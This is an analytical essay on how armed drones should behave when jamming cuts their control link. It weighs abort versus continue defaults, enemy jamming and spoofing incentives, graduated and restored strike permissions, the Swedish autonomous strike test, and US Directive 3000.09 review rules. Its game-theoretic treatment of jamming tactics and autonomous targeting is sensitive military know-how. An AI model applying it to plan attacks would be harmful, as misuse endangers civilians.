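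In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter defended the US Air Force's fail-safe rule, under which nuclear-armed bombers turned for home unless they received an order to continue. He argued that if some radios failed during a real attack, only a small percentage of the force would turn back. If bombers instead flew on unless recalled, one crew that missed the recall after a false alarm could start a war. The small percentage assumes that radios fail at random. Wohlstetter also warns that an enemy may jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send them, and an enemy who blocked the order to continue could send most of the force home. The fail-safe rule could still be right, because no number of destroyed targets would make up for starting a nuclear war by mistake.

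### The sanctuary argument

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that weapons should lose permissions as their evidence gets worse. He raises an objection to his own proposal, which is that an enemy who knows that jamming restricts a weapon will jam continuously to create a sanctuary, an area that weapons can't attack because it is being jammed.

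Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking communications, navigation and sensors. He writes that letting a weapon keep its full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission" and doesn't defeat the jamming. This is a good answer if the enemy would jam just as much anyway, as in the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't address the row above, where the enemy jams because the drones turn back. The word "simply" is also an overstatement, since a drone that continues in the example still hits its target half the time.

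The example shows when each of them is right. Assume that the defender loses 10 points when the drone destroys the target. Jamming a drone that aborts saves the defender 8 points on average. Jamming a drone that continues saves only 3, because it lowers the drone's chance of success from 80% to 50%. A defender will then behave in one of three ways:

- If jamming costs less than 3 points, the defender jams whatever the drone's default is.
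- If it costs between 3 and 8 points, the defender jams only drones that abort.
- If it costs more than 8 points, the defender doesn't jam at all.

Jamming must cost between 3 and 8 for a cautious default to create a sanctuary that a mission-completion default would remove. When jamming is very cheap, the enemy jams the drones under either default. When it is very expensive, a cautious default has almost no disadvantage for its owner. The cost varies by place, so an enemy might jam some missions and not others.

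The jammer's range also matters. A drone can lock on to its target from outside the range of a portable jammer, but a jammer with a range of 10 km covers 314 square kilometres. If a drone loses its link at the edge of that area, before its operator has found a target, it can carry on only by searching for one itself. So the sanctuary is largest where the weapon must act most independently to carry on, and where the 2% in the example is most likely to be too low.

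### Would the enemy jam anyway?

Jamming also blocks the defender's own drones on the same frequencies, and it reveals the jammer's position to anyone with the right receiver. In May 2024 the US Air Force awarded a contract worth about $23.6 million for seekers that let bombs home in on GPS jammers, according to The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*. The seekers were for the JDAM-ER, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a winged, satellite-guided one. Russian jamming had badly affected these bombs in Ukraine.

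Attacking jammers this way can do more to support a cautious default than changing the software would. If a jammer is worth 20 points to its owner and has a 40% chance of being hit each time it transmits, the owner loses an average of 8 points per use and no longer gains from jamming, even against a drone that turns back. But the method works best against big transmitters. In open air, doubling a jammer's range takes roughly four times the power, so a jammer that covers 10 km is much easier to detect than one that covers 300 metres. Armies have too many small jammers to bomb them all, and destroying a backpack jammer isn't worth using a winged bomb.

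The best reason to think jammers would keep running is that they also protect against other weapons. The Aviationist's *Ukrainian JDAM-ERs Will Be Equipped With Home-On GPS Jam Seekers* (2024) reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the effectiveness of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6%. A Russian commander wouldn't switch off that protection just because some drones could fly despite the jamming.

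The Excalibur example concerns navigation signals, however, and a commander could leave a GPS jammer on while turning off one that blocks control links. The better reason to keep blocking control links is that the great majority of drones still depended on them when Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026. A soldier who hears a drone can't tell which kind it is and will switch the jammer on. As long as that is true, one army's choice of default for a minority of its drones will hardly affect how often its enemy jams.

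That could change if most drones carried on without a link. Armies would then have less reason to buy jammers and more reason to buy guns, nets and interceptor drones. NDU Press (2024), the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists jamming as one defence among several, alongside conventional weapons, directed energy and attacks on drone launch sites. It says that valuable fixed sites may have strong defences, while mobile targets may have little or no specialised protection against drones. An oil refinery would probably keep its jammers whatever the attacker's default. A supply convoy might carry a jammer only if it worked well, so the sanctuary argument is probably strongest for moving targets far behind the front.

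The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often the same units jam drones that turn back and drones that don't. Without it, the claim that cautious defaults let the enemy make an area safe by jamming rests on a guess about how hard it is for the enemy to jam. That guess may be wrong for trenches now, even if it turns out to be right for convoys in two years.

### Jamming to cause a wrongful attack

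The sanctuary argument assumes that the enemy only wants to save the target. As Senator Gallego warned, an enemy may also gain if a drone wrongly hits its owner's troops or allies. A ruthless government could even welcome an attack on its own citizens for its propaganda value.

This can reverse the sanctuary argument. If the enemy gains all 300 points that the drone's owner loses from a wrongful attack, a 2% chance of one is worth 6 points to the enemy. Jamming a drone that continues is then worth 3 + 6 = 9 points, compared with 8 for a drone that aborts, so the mission-completion default now attracts more jamming than the cautious one. In general, if continuing after a lost link is worse for the owner on average than aborting, an enemy who gains whatever the owner loses has more reason to jam a drone that continues.

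The enemy can also choose when to cut the link. An accidental failure may happen with or without civilians nearby, but someone watching the drone approach can wait until a bus pulls up beside the truck. If careful timing raises the chance of a wrongful attack from 2% to 5%, continuing is worth 5 − 15 = −10 points instead of −1. An army that estimated the risk from accidental link failures would therefore underestimate it in war. Modern War Institute notes that US policy already requires testers to try autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt. This is the right requirement, though a test team may not be as inventive as a wartime enemy.

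Some weapons make this easier by switching to a more autonomous mode when they lose contact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes systems that use autonomy as a "fail-safe" so that they can complete their missions despite interference. Wohlstetter used the word to mean nearly the opposite. Switching modes this way also lets the enemy's jammer operator decide when the weapon leaves human control.

A cautious default removes most of this danger, because a jammed drone doesn't attack anyone. It does give the enemy another kind of opportunity.

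### Ambushes on the way home

PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)* quotes the FAA's definition of lost link, under which the aircraft "will perform a predictable or planned maneuver". Air traffic controllers want this predictability, but it also helps a gunner who has worked out where the drone will go.

An enemy who jams the link knows roughly where the drone lost contact, and the scouting drone in Corbett's Modern War Institute essay would fly back towards that spot. The enemy could leave the jammer on and put a machine gun there. A stored route to a fixed recovery point is no safer once a few drones have flown it, because the enemy can learn the route. If the Iranian account of the RQ-170 is right, an enemy can also use false GPS signals to divert a drone on its way home.

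The risk of ambush on the way home is a better reason to vary the route than to continue the attack. The example gave aborting a score of 0, which assumes that the drone gets back. If the drone is worth 4 points and ambushes destroy three in ten returning drones, aborting loses 1.2 points on average. That is slightly worse than continuing, but only if the score for continuing leaves out the risk to the drone. A reusable drone also has to fly home after an attack, and a single-use drone destroys itself in the attack, which loses its owner all 4 points.

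Varying the route is fairly simple. Planners can store several recovery points and have the drone pick one, or change the points every day. The drone could also leave the jammed area by a different route from the one it took in. It needs enough fuel for each alternative, and each has to avoid towns and borders, so a drone near the limit of its range may have only one usable route.

### Keeping the default secret

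In game theory, a Stackelberg game is a contest in which one side, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, responds. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a survey of ways to keep links working, describes one model in which satellites and drones lead and the jammer follows, and another in which a jammer on a drone leads and users on the ground follow. A lost-link default that the enemy knows makes the drone's owner the leader. Keeping the default secret stops the enemy from responding to it.

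An army in the example would do best if its drones aborted but the enemy believed they would continue. The enemy would then jam only 10% of missions, and the army would score 7.2, the highest score in the table, with no wrongful attacks by jammed drones.

Armed forces already keep some settings secret for similar reasons. US joint doctrine on electronic warfare, *JP 3-13.1*, calls these "wartime reserve modes". They are ways of operating radars, radios or weapons that a force holds back until war, because an enemy who had studied them could prepare a countermeasure. A lost-link default would fit this definition well.

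An army that used a drone in large numbers couldn't keep its default secret for long. If half the drones carried on after losing contact, the chance that five jammed drones would all turn back would be about 3%, so an enemy who saw five turn back could be fairly sure that most drones of that type did the same. Captured drones would reveal more, since the default is stored in their software. Secrecy is more useful for a small number of expensive weapons that an army saves for the first days of a war.

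An enemy might also take an army's silence about its default as a sign that the default is cautious. An army whose drones carry on when jammed has a reason to say so, because it wants to discourage jamming, while one whose drones turn back has a reason to say nothing or to lie. The enemy therefore couldn't take a public statement at face value, and would probably jam a few drones to find out.

### Leaving the default to chance

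An army could also make its default unpredictable. Before launch, a program would randomly set each drone to abort or continue if it lost its link. The enemy could estimate the odds by watching earlier drones but could not know what the next one would do.

In the example, if a share *r* of drones continue, jamming saves the defender 8 − 5*r* points on average. If the defender gives up 5 points to jam, jamming stops being worthwhile once slightly more than 60% of the drones continue. The army would then deter jamming as well as if every drone continued, with about 40% fewer wrongful attacks.

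The enemy can randomise its jamming too. *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* (2017) analyses a contest between a jammer and a controller that sends commands over an unreliable link. If the jammer gains something by staying quiet, for instance because the controller monitors the link for anything unusual, its best strategy can be to jam at random. Some of the failures it causes will then look like ordinary link failures, which makes it harder for the drone's owner to learn whether the enemy is responding to the default. Intermittent jamming can also disrupt weapons that regain permissions when their link returns.

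A random draw doesn't improve any individual attack. In the example, continuing after a lost link is still worth −1 for the drones that the draw selects. The army accepts those expected losses because they discourage jamming on other missions. A commander can defend that if every attack would be lawful and tolerable without a link. If some wouldn't be, as with a long search in an area where civilians drive, the draw doesn't make them acceptable, and a family that lost someone would learn that the weapon had attacked because of a random number.

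That leaves a fairly small role for choosing at random between stopping and attacking. Doing so makes sense when both options are acceptable and the army mainly wants to make jamming less attractive. Choosing at random among cautious responses, such as different return routes, waiting areas or altitudes, is much easier to justify because none of them involves an attack.

### What unpredictability costs

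A drone whose behaviour is hard for the enemy to predict can also be hard for its own side to predict. Air-defence crews may shoot down an aircraft that comes home by an unfamiliar route, and a helicopter pilot needs to know which airspace a returning drone might cross. Soldiers sent to collect a drone from a field need to know that it has abandoned its attack for good and isn't waiting for a timer to run out.

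In principle, the answer is to share the plan with friendly forces and hide it from the enemy. Planners could draw the day's routes at random each morning and send them to air-defence units and aircrews, protected like the day's passwords. But this kind of information already fails to reach some units near the front, as Jajcay's team found when it lost drones to its own side's jamming. A gun crew that hadn't received the day's routes would see an unidentified drone coming from the enemy's direction and probably fire.

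More variety also means more to test. With four possible responses to a lost link and three routes for each, testers have 12 combinations to check, and they have to check them all again for jamming that also affects GPS. A fault in one procedure was enough to send the Fire Scout astray, and rarely used combinations are the most likely to contain an unnoticed fault.

In peacetime, little offsets these drawbacks, since civilian aircraft share the sky and few people are trying to jam the link. An army could fly with one published default in peacetime and load a secret set of routes when war began. It would have to practise the secret routes somewhere the enemy couldn't watch, or its crews would be using them for the first time in combat.

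## Is there a workable middle between stopping and carrying on?

A weapon that loses its link could stop attacking but go on flying, watching and reporting, or it could go on attacking under tighter limits. Designs like these use graduated permissions, which means the weapon loses some permitted actions, but not all, as its link or the evidence from its sensors gets worse.

Corbett's scouting drone, which follows its commander's intent when it loses contact, is a simple version of a middle course. Designers of more elaborate versions have to decide which permissions the weapon loses first, how far its permission to attack narrows, and what must happen before it regains a permission.

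### Permissions that can outlast the link

In an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out without new human input. Legal authority belongs to commanders and operators, not the software, and the permission state is the engineering version of what they have approved.

Oktenli considers actions that include navigating, transmitting, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out. Each needs different evidence. To fly home, a drone needs a reasonable estimate of its position. To track a truck, it needs a working camera. To attack the truck, it needs both, along with recent evidence that this is the right truck and that nothing protected is nearby. Losing the link removes only some of this evidence, so Oktenli wants the weapon to lose only the permissions that depend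 on the missing evidence.

The practical reason for separating the actions is that mistakes in most of them do little harm. A drone that tracks or reports the wrong truck wastes fuel or an analyst's time. Navigation is a partial exception, because the drone may stray over a border.

Some drone software can already run reconnaissance without triggering an approach to the target. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes one such system, from a Swedish company. If the radio link fails, the drone stores what it has detected and sends it when the link returns. Customers can choose how much of the system's autonomy to use, within their rules of engagement.

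### Ways to narrow an attack

Under the tightest limit, the fifth of the six defaults, the weapon may attack only a target that an operator selected before the link failed. This works as long as the weapon keeps the target in view. If the target disappears behind a building, the software has to determine whether the vehicle that comes out is the same one.

A looser limit restricts the weapon to a class of target. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, detected submarines by sound, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work judges the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. The limit was safe largely because of where the mine lay, and the same kind of limit is much weaker for trucks on a public road.

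Limits on area vary widely. The CBU-105, a bomb US forces used in Iraq in 2003, released 40 small warheads that could each select an armoured vehicle without human help. It worked best over an area of about 460 by 150 metres. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which Pentagon leaders refused to field, could search an area more than 2,000 times as large.

The longer a weapon takes to arrive, the larger the area a moving target could be in. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and then searched the whole area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A time limit keeps that area small and reduces the risk that the attack is no longer justified. If that risk grows by 1% a minute, as in the earlier illustration, a commander who will accept a total of 5% should let permission to attack expire after about five minutes.

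Designers can also require two sensors to agree on a target. In the earlier example of a road with mixed traffic, the recognition software correctly flagged 18 military trucks and wrongly flagged about 20 civilian vehicles. If a second sensor were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the pair would flag 16 trucks and, on most days, no civilian vehicles. But sensors often fail together, because fog affects several of them at once and a civilian lorry of the same model as a military truck has the same shape and the same hot engine. If the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first's mistakes, the pair would wrongly flag about two civilian vehicles.

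The last limit forbids attacks near protected sites. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest 500 metres around hospitals and schools. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres, so a dozen of them would put much of a small town off limits. That may be the right result, but a commander should know it before launch. The limit also depends on a complete map, and a clinic that opened in a basement last week won't be on it.

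A protected-site limit also doesn't help if the attacker leaves a civilian place off the list. In July 2026 a Russian drone reportedly selected and hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia by itself, killing three civilians, according to the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. If the drone's programmers had listed petrol stations as targets, more accurate recognition would only have made such attacks more reliable.

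### Oktenli's rule for giving permissions back

Suppose a loitering munition loses its link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke obscures its camera. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the munition gets one good position reading, or the link returns for a moment. If the software handles recovery by simply reversing its rules for failure, that one improvement can restore full permission while the other problems remain.

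Oktenli argues that permissions should contract immediately and recover deliberately. The proposal has four parts:

1. Before the military fields a weapon, its designers write down the evidence that each action needs, such as healthy sensors, sound navigation, fresh data and a target outside any protected area. Lawyers and commanders review the list then, instead of discovering it after an accident.
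2. If a mandatory condition fails, the weapon loses the permission at once. It gets the permission back only after good evidence has lasted for some time, a separate source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these.
3. A restored permission belongs to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the navigation fix or the version of the recognition software changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses.
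4. Testers attack the restoration rule itself. They try to make the weapon recover too early, and they record its permissions throughout the test.

Without the third part, an operator's approval could pass to a target nobody had looked at. For example, the operator may approve an attack on a truck in one image, and the drone may then lose that truck and find another.

Oktenli would let the waiting time vary by weapon. A gun defending a base against a mass of incoming drones can't wait 30 seconds to resume firing, while a loitering munition near a village probably should. He would have the Pentagon specify the process and let each programme choose its numbers. This is sensible, though a programme could follow the process and still choose a waiting time of half a second.

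### Hysteresis and pulsed jamming

Engineers use hysteresis, which means setting different points for switching on and off, to stop machines from switching back and forth. A thermostat with a single setting of 20°C would turn a boiler on and off whenever the temperature wavered around 20°C. One that turns the boiler on at 19°C and off at 21°C has hysteresis.

A weapon could work the same way, losing permission to attack when its confidence in the target falls below 80% and regaining it only after confidence has stayed above 95% for a while. Otherwise its permissions may change every few seconds, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

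The waiting time makes a weapon less likely to regain its permission by chance. Suppose that conditions are bad, but that each second there is a 10% chance of a reading that looks good. Over a minute, a weapon that needs only one good reading has a 99.8% chance of regaining its permission. If it needs five in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

An enemy can produce the same effect on purpose. If a jammer transmits for five seconds and then stops for five, a weapon without hysteresis gains and loses its permission six times a minute. Worse, an enemy who wants to provoke a wrongful attack can choose when the weapon may fire. A 30-second wait defeats the regular pulses and makes this kind of timing much harder.

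But slow restoration lets an enemy keep a weapon from attacking with less jamming. If one second of jamming removes permission to attack and 30 seconds of uninterrupted contact restore it, an enemy who transmits for one second in every 20 can hold the weapon back indefinitely, although the link works 95% of the time. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He offers this as a reason for slow restoration, but the same advantages help an enemy who only wants to save the target.

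There are two partial remedies. Permission ends immediately only when a condition that designers have made mandatory fails, and they can exempt a one-second gap in the link if the weapon still has the target in view. An operator can also use the 19 seconds when the link works to look at the target and approve the attack again. Neither remedy helps when the pulses disrupt navigation or the sensors instead of the link.

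### Does this answer the sanctuary objection?

Oktenli's first reply to the sanctuary objection didn't deal with an enemy who jams because jamming makes the weapon turn back. His second, better reply is to plan a minimum set of useful actions that jamming can't take away. The weapon may lose permission to attack but still navigate, watch, track a target, change position, relay data or return. It may also keep permission to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other classes require fresh confirmation from outside.

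The earlier example shows roughly how much this helps. In that example, a cautious default led to extra jamming whenever jamming cost the defender between 3 and 8 points. Suppose instead that a jammed drone stops attacking but brings back the target's position, and that artillery then destroys the target, worth 10 points, a quarter of the time. Jamming the drone now saves the defender only 5.5 points instead of 8. Caution therefore leads to extra jamming only when jamming costs between 3 and 5.5 points, a range half as wide as before, and the drone still makes no attack by itself.

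The size of this benefit depends on whether the target is still there when the report arrives. So the second reply reduces the sanctuary for targets that stay put but does little about the moving targets for which the sanctuary argument is strongest. Letting the drone keep attacking some classes of target would do more, but it would also bring back the risk of a wrongful attack.

### A loitering munition and an air-defence radar

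Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition against an air-defence radar near a small town. The commander approves attacks on that type of radar within a box 5 km on each side, but not within 500 metres of the town's hospital. Permission to attack expires ten minutes after the link fails. The munition has a camera and a receiver that picks up the radar's transmissions. The details are invented.

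| Link | Flying, watching and reporting | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Searches the box and sends live video | Any radar of the approved type that the operator confirms |
| Intermittent | Searches the box and sends images and positions when it can | Only radars the operator has confirmed, while the munition keeps them in view |
| Lost for two minutes | Stays in the box, tracks the radar and stores its reports | Only the radar confirmed before the link failed, if the munition has tracked it without a break, both sensors match and the hospital is over 500 metres away |
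| Lost for more than ten minutes | Leaves by a stored route, then lands at a recovery point or self-neutralises over empty ground | None |
| Restored | Sends its stored reports and live video | None until the link has held for 30 seconds and the operator has confirmed the radar again from current images |

At two minutes the munition may finish an attack but not look for a new target. A commander could loosen this limit and let the munition attack any radar of the same type in the box. Air-defence radars are about the best targets for this, because civilian vehicles don't transmit anything similar. Under US policy the munition would then count as an autonomous weapon and be subject to the approval rules for such weapons.

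The radar's crew can respond by ceasing to transmit. The receiver then has nothing to match, and the munition loses its permission to attack. This saves the radar, but the radar can't guide missiles at other aircraft while it is off, so the circling munition is still useful. If the crew transmits for only ten seconds at a time, the waiting time may prevent the munition from ever attacking. A commander who can't accept that will want a shorter waiting time, and will have to accept more risk from false signals.

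The ten-minute limit suits a large radar that needs time to pack up and move. For a truck on a busy road, the same table might need a limit of 30 seconds, and a limit that short would be almost the same as a cautious default.

### The Swedish test

In January 2026, a small drone over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that people had defined the mission, set its parameters and started the system, and that a pilot stood by but never stepped in. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map people had drawn.

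Scaleout supplied the software. The drone was an ALMA, part of a BAE Systems Bofors project to build cheap autonomous attack drones, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026).

The test shows that a small drone can choose and hit a target within limits that people set beforehand. It provides much less evidence about lost links. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes the drones as needing "zero external comms", but InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout the exercise. Both can be true if the software didn't use the link. But if the link stayed up, the test didn't involve giving up or regaining permissions. A single successful strike also can't establish an error rate, and a test range has no civilian traffic to complicate targeting. BAE's press release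 about the three-day event didn't mention the strike.

Scaleout's account of a winter test at Karlskoga is more technically detailed. It names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, so it may describe another flight. The system covered 5 km at −18°C and looked for launcher, command and radar vehicles. It estimated each vehicle's position from its apparent size in the image, and averaging many images brought the estimate to within one or two metres. Heavy fog made detection harder.

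Two features of Scaleout's design are hard to reconcile with graduated permissions. When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit as soon as it detects the target again above a set level of confidence. This resembles the quick recovery that Oktenli warns against. The software also constantly updates its ranking of targets, so it can switch without operator input to a more valuable vehicle that comes into view. A weapon limited to a target that a person had selected would have to turn this feature off when the link failed. That may not be difficult, because the system is modular.

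Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in a test, ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets and struck them with no human involved in the final decision (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Ukraine hasn't confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons. If his claim is true, the drones gained freedom to attack when they lost contact, which is the reverse of graduated permissions.

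### Limits that depend on doubtful evidence

A boundary on a map protects people only if the weapon locates itself correctly. In 2026 Russian jamming sent Ukrainian drones off course near Russia's border with NATO, according to WTOP's *NATO allies war game tests response to Russia and to US support* (2026). Spoofing can be worse than jamming because the weapon may not detect it. If false signals shift the weapon's calculated position by 2 km, the attack area and the circle around the hospital shift by the same distance, and the munition can hit people near the hospital while its software records the attack as legal.

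Checking a weapon's satellite position against motion sensors and a camera view of the ground makes it harder for an enemy to mislead the weapon with fake satellite signals. But motion sensors drift over time, and snow or fog can hide the landmarks the camera needs.

Limits on target class likewise depend on recognition software, which can assign high confidence to a wrong identification. Slow restoration filters out evidence that comes and goes, but a decoy that looks like a radar for one second will usually still look like one 30 seconds later, and false GPS signals can also be steady. Requiring confirmation from an independent source protects better than waiting, as long as the enemy can't fool both sources with the same trick.

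Every added state also needs testing. A weapon with the five link conditions in the table, three navigation conditions (good, doubtful and lost) and three sensor conditions (matching, conflicting and blind) has 45 possible states and 1,980 possible changes between them. Testing each change once, at ten minutes per test, would take 330 hours of flying. Simulation can cover most of these changes, and many will be impossible or trivial, but an enemy will look for any that testers skipped.

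US rules already require much of this work. According to Oktenli, the Defense Department's Manual 5000.101 requires testers of autonomous systems to include electronic attack and deliberately misleading inputs, and to explore failed and degraded states throughout a system's life. He thinks testers still need a standard record of what the weapon had permission to do at each moment of a test. It would show whether permission to attack ended when it should have, whether pulsed jamming made it switch on and off, and whether old evidence survived a software update.

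Software updates may be the hardest part. Scaleout's recognition models can adapt from desert to city within a day, 24 Канал reports. This is very useful when the enemy changes its camouflage, but it means that earlier tests were done on software the drone no longer runs. Oktenli's third rule would cancel a permission if the software version changed during a mission, but it doesn't cover how a commander should decide whether to give the new version the same permissions.

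An army can make the testing manageable by using fewer states. A munition could have just three: in contact with its operator, finishing an attack on a confirmed target within a time limit, and not attacking. That leaves six possible changes between states to test, few enough for a tired crew to remember. If only an operator can restore permission to attack, the enemy has no automatic recovery rule to manipulate. But a munition that briefly loses its target while out of contact then can't resume the attack, even if the target comes straight back into view.

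## Who decides what the weapon will do?

Before a drone takes off, many people have a say in its lost-link default. Officials write a national policy, officers specify what the weapon must do, and a manufacturer writes the software. Lawyers and testers examine the result, a commander or mission planner chooses the settings for the day, and soldiers sometimes change them. The United States has published enough of its rules for outsiders to trace most of this process.

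Under US policy, who decides depends on what the drone would do after losing contact. A commander can generally choose whether it turns back or finishes an attack on a target its operator selected, if the drone was built and tested with both settings. If the drone would search for new targets, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials normally have to approve the weapon first.

### The 2012 rule on lost communications

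Ashton Carter, then US deputy defense secretary, signed the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they could not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack on a truck its operator had chosen, but it could not look for another target.

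The sentence was a condition for using the ordinary approval process, not an absolute ban. A weapon that failed the condition could still go ahead if the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The sentence is missing from the 2023 version, which the Pentagon presented as a modest revision. Garamone wrote in an official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, told reporters that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

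The US Department of Defense has replaced the old sentence with one that exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in his notes on the new one, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), that the change makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review. His comment on the new paragraph doesn't discuss the old sentence.

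The drafters may have thought the broader wording made the old sentence unnecessary. They would be largely right about a deliberate fallback mode. A drone that switches to searching for targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it needs approval at the same level as before.

The two versions differ more for a drone that selects a new target by mistake. Suppose its tracking software loses the chosen truck behind a building, then locks on to a different truck that comes out. The 2012 version of the directive specifically required designers to prevent this fault in drones that had lost their link. Under the 2023 version, the drone doesn't need senior review, because nobody intended it to have an autonomous mode.

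Only a general duty to minimise failures remains, and it allows some risk of unintended engagements for the sake of the mission. The department's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and degraded communications, so a programme that ignored lost links would still break the policy. But a judgement about acceptable risk has replaced a firm design rule, and testers no longer have a specific requirement to test against.

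The 2023 version is stricter in another respect. The 2012 directive required weapons to complete their attacks within the time their commander intended, and the new one adds a limit on geographic area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and area.

### What a searching drone would need

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a mode to an existing semi-autonomous drone so that it searches for targets after it loses contact. Under the 2023 directive, the approval process has three main steps:

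1. The programme has to treat the modified drone as an autonomous weapon, even if the new mode switches on only when the link fails and the older version is already in service.
2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve it. They have to verify that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and that it accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets.
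3. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By then testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

Since all three officials must agree at each stage, any one of them can block the weapon. Only the deputy secretary can bypass them, by granting a waiver for urgent military need. The waiver covers the senior review but not the limits on time and area or the general testing rules, which are in other parts of the directive. In 2012 the department expressly excluded legal review from any waiver. The current waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review each weapon.

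A searching drone could pass all these steps. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in 2023. He added that it doesn't cover science and technology work, the early research before a formal programme. The department's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Engineers could therefore build such a drone and fly it on a test range before any senior official had to decide whether it was acceptable.

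Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has approved a weapon of this kind. The Pentagon would not discuss its reviews in the year the new version took effect, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It was still largely silent about them in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Just Security knows of no report that the US military has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also of no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't.

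One official went further in NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the US mission to the United Nations described in 2016 as deliberately flexible, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no further input from an operator. If the official was describing current practice, which is possible, no US drone now searches for targets after losing contact, but the written policy would allow it.

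### Guns that defend uncrewed boats

The rules are less clear for a gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down incoming drones by itself. The Pentagon's 2012 policy exempted automatic defences from senior review only if they protected staffed bases or crewed vessels, where people could switch off a faulty gun by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

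The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons that target equipment, not people. If the boat loses its link, nobody is supervising the gun. The department defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even after a failure, and it counts jamming as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a gun that keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut off its operator doesn't qualify for the exemption and should go to the senior officials. A programme manager could reply that the gun's design allows supervision whenever the link works, and that the definition requires nothing more.

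The lost-link default therefore affects both who has to approve a weapon and who can choose its setting later:

| What the weapon does without a link | Approval before fielding | Who can choose this for a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, loiters, lands or self-neutralises | Ordinary acquisition process, with legal review and testing | Commander or mission planner |
| Finishes an attack on a target an operator selected | Ordinary acquisition process, with legal review and testing | Commander or mission planner, within the tested limits |
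| Searches for and attacks new targets | The ordinary process plus two rounds of approval by three senior officials, or a waiver | Commander, but only for uses that the approval covers |
| Keeps defending an uncrewed boat by itself | Ordinary process if it still counts as operator-supervised, otherwise senior approval | Commander, within the tested limits |

### Requirements and software

A military requirement can settle a drone's lost-link default before anyone writes the software, even if the officers who wrote the requirement never discussed that default. Commanders of US forces in each region tell the chairman of the Joint Chiefs what they need, and the chairman assesses the requirements for new weapons, including the most important performance figures. If one of those figures is the share of targets a drone must hit under heavy jamming, a manufacturer can hardly meet it with a drone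 that turns back when it loses contact.

The programme office, whose staff want the programme to move quickly, then makes the first judgement about which kind of weapon it has. Since 2023, an office that believes its weapon is exempt from senior review has had to record that decision before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as a new box to tick, which should stop weapons from missing a review they need. A working group of officials can advise on difficult cases, but only when a service or agency asks.

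How manufacturers describe their weapons matters, and a Just Security article warns that defence companies will use whatever terms win contracts. Its example is Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks in groups. By some measures they could count as autonomous weapons. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision to attack, so in practice the drones were semi-autonomous. An Altius used that way can't start an attack without a link to its operator. Removing that restriction might only require changing procedure and a few settings, not the aircraft.

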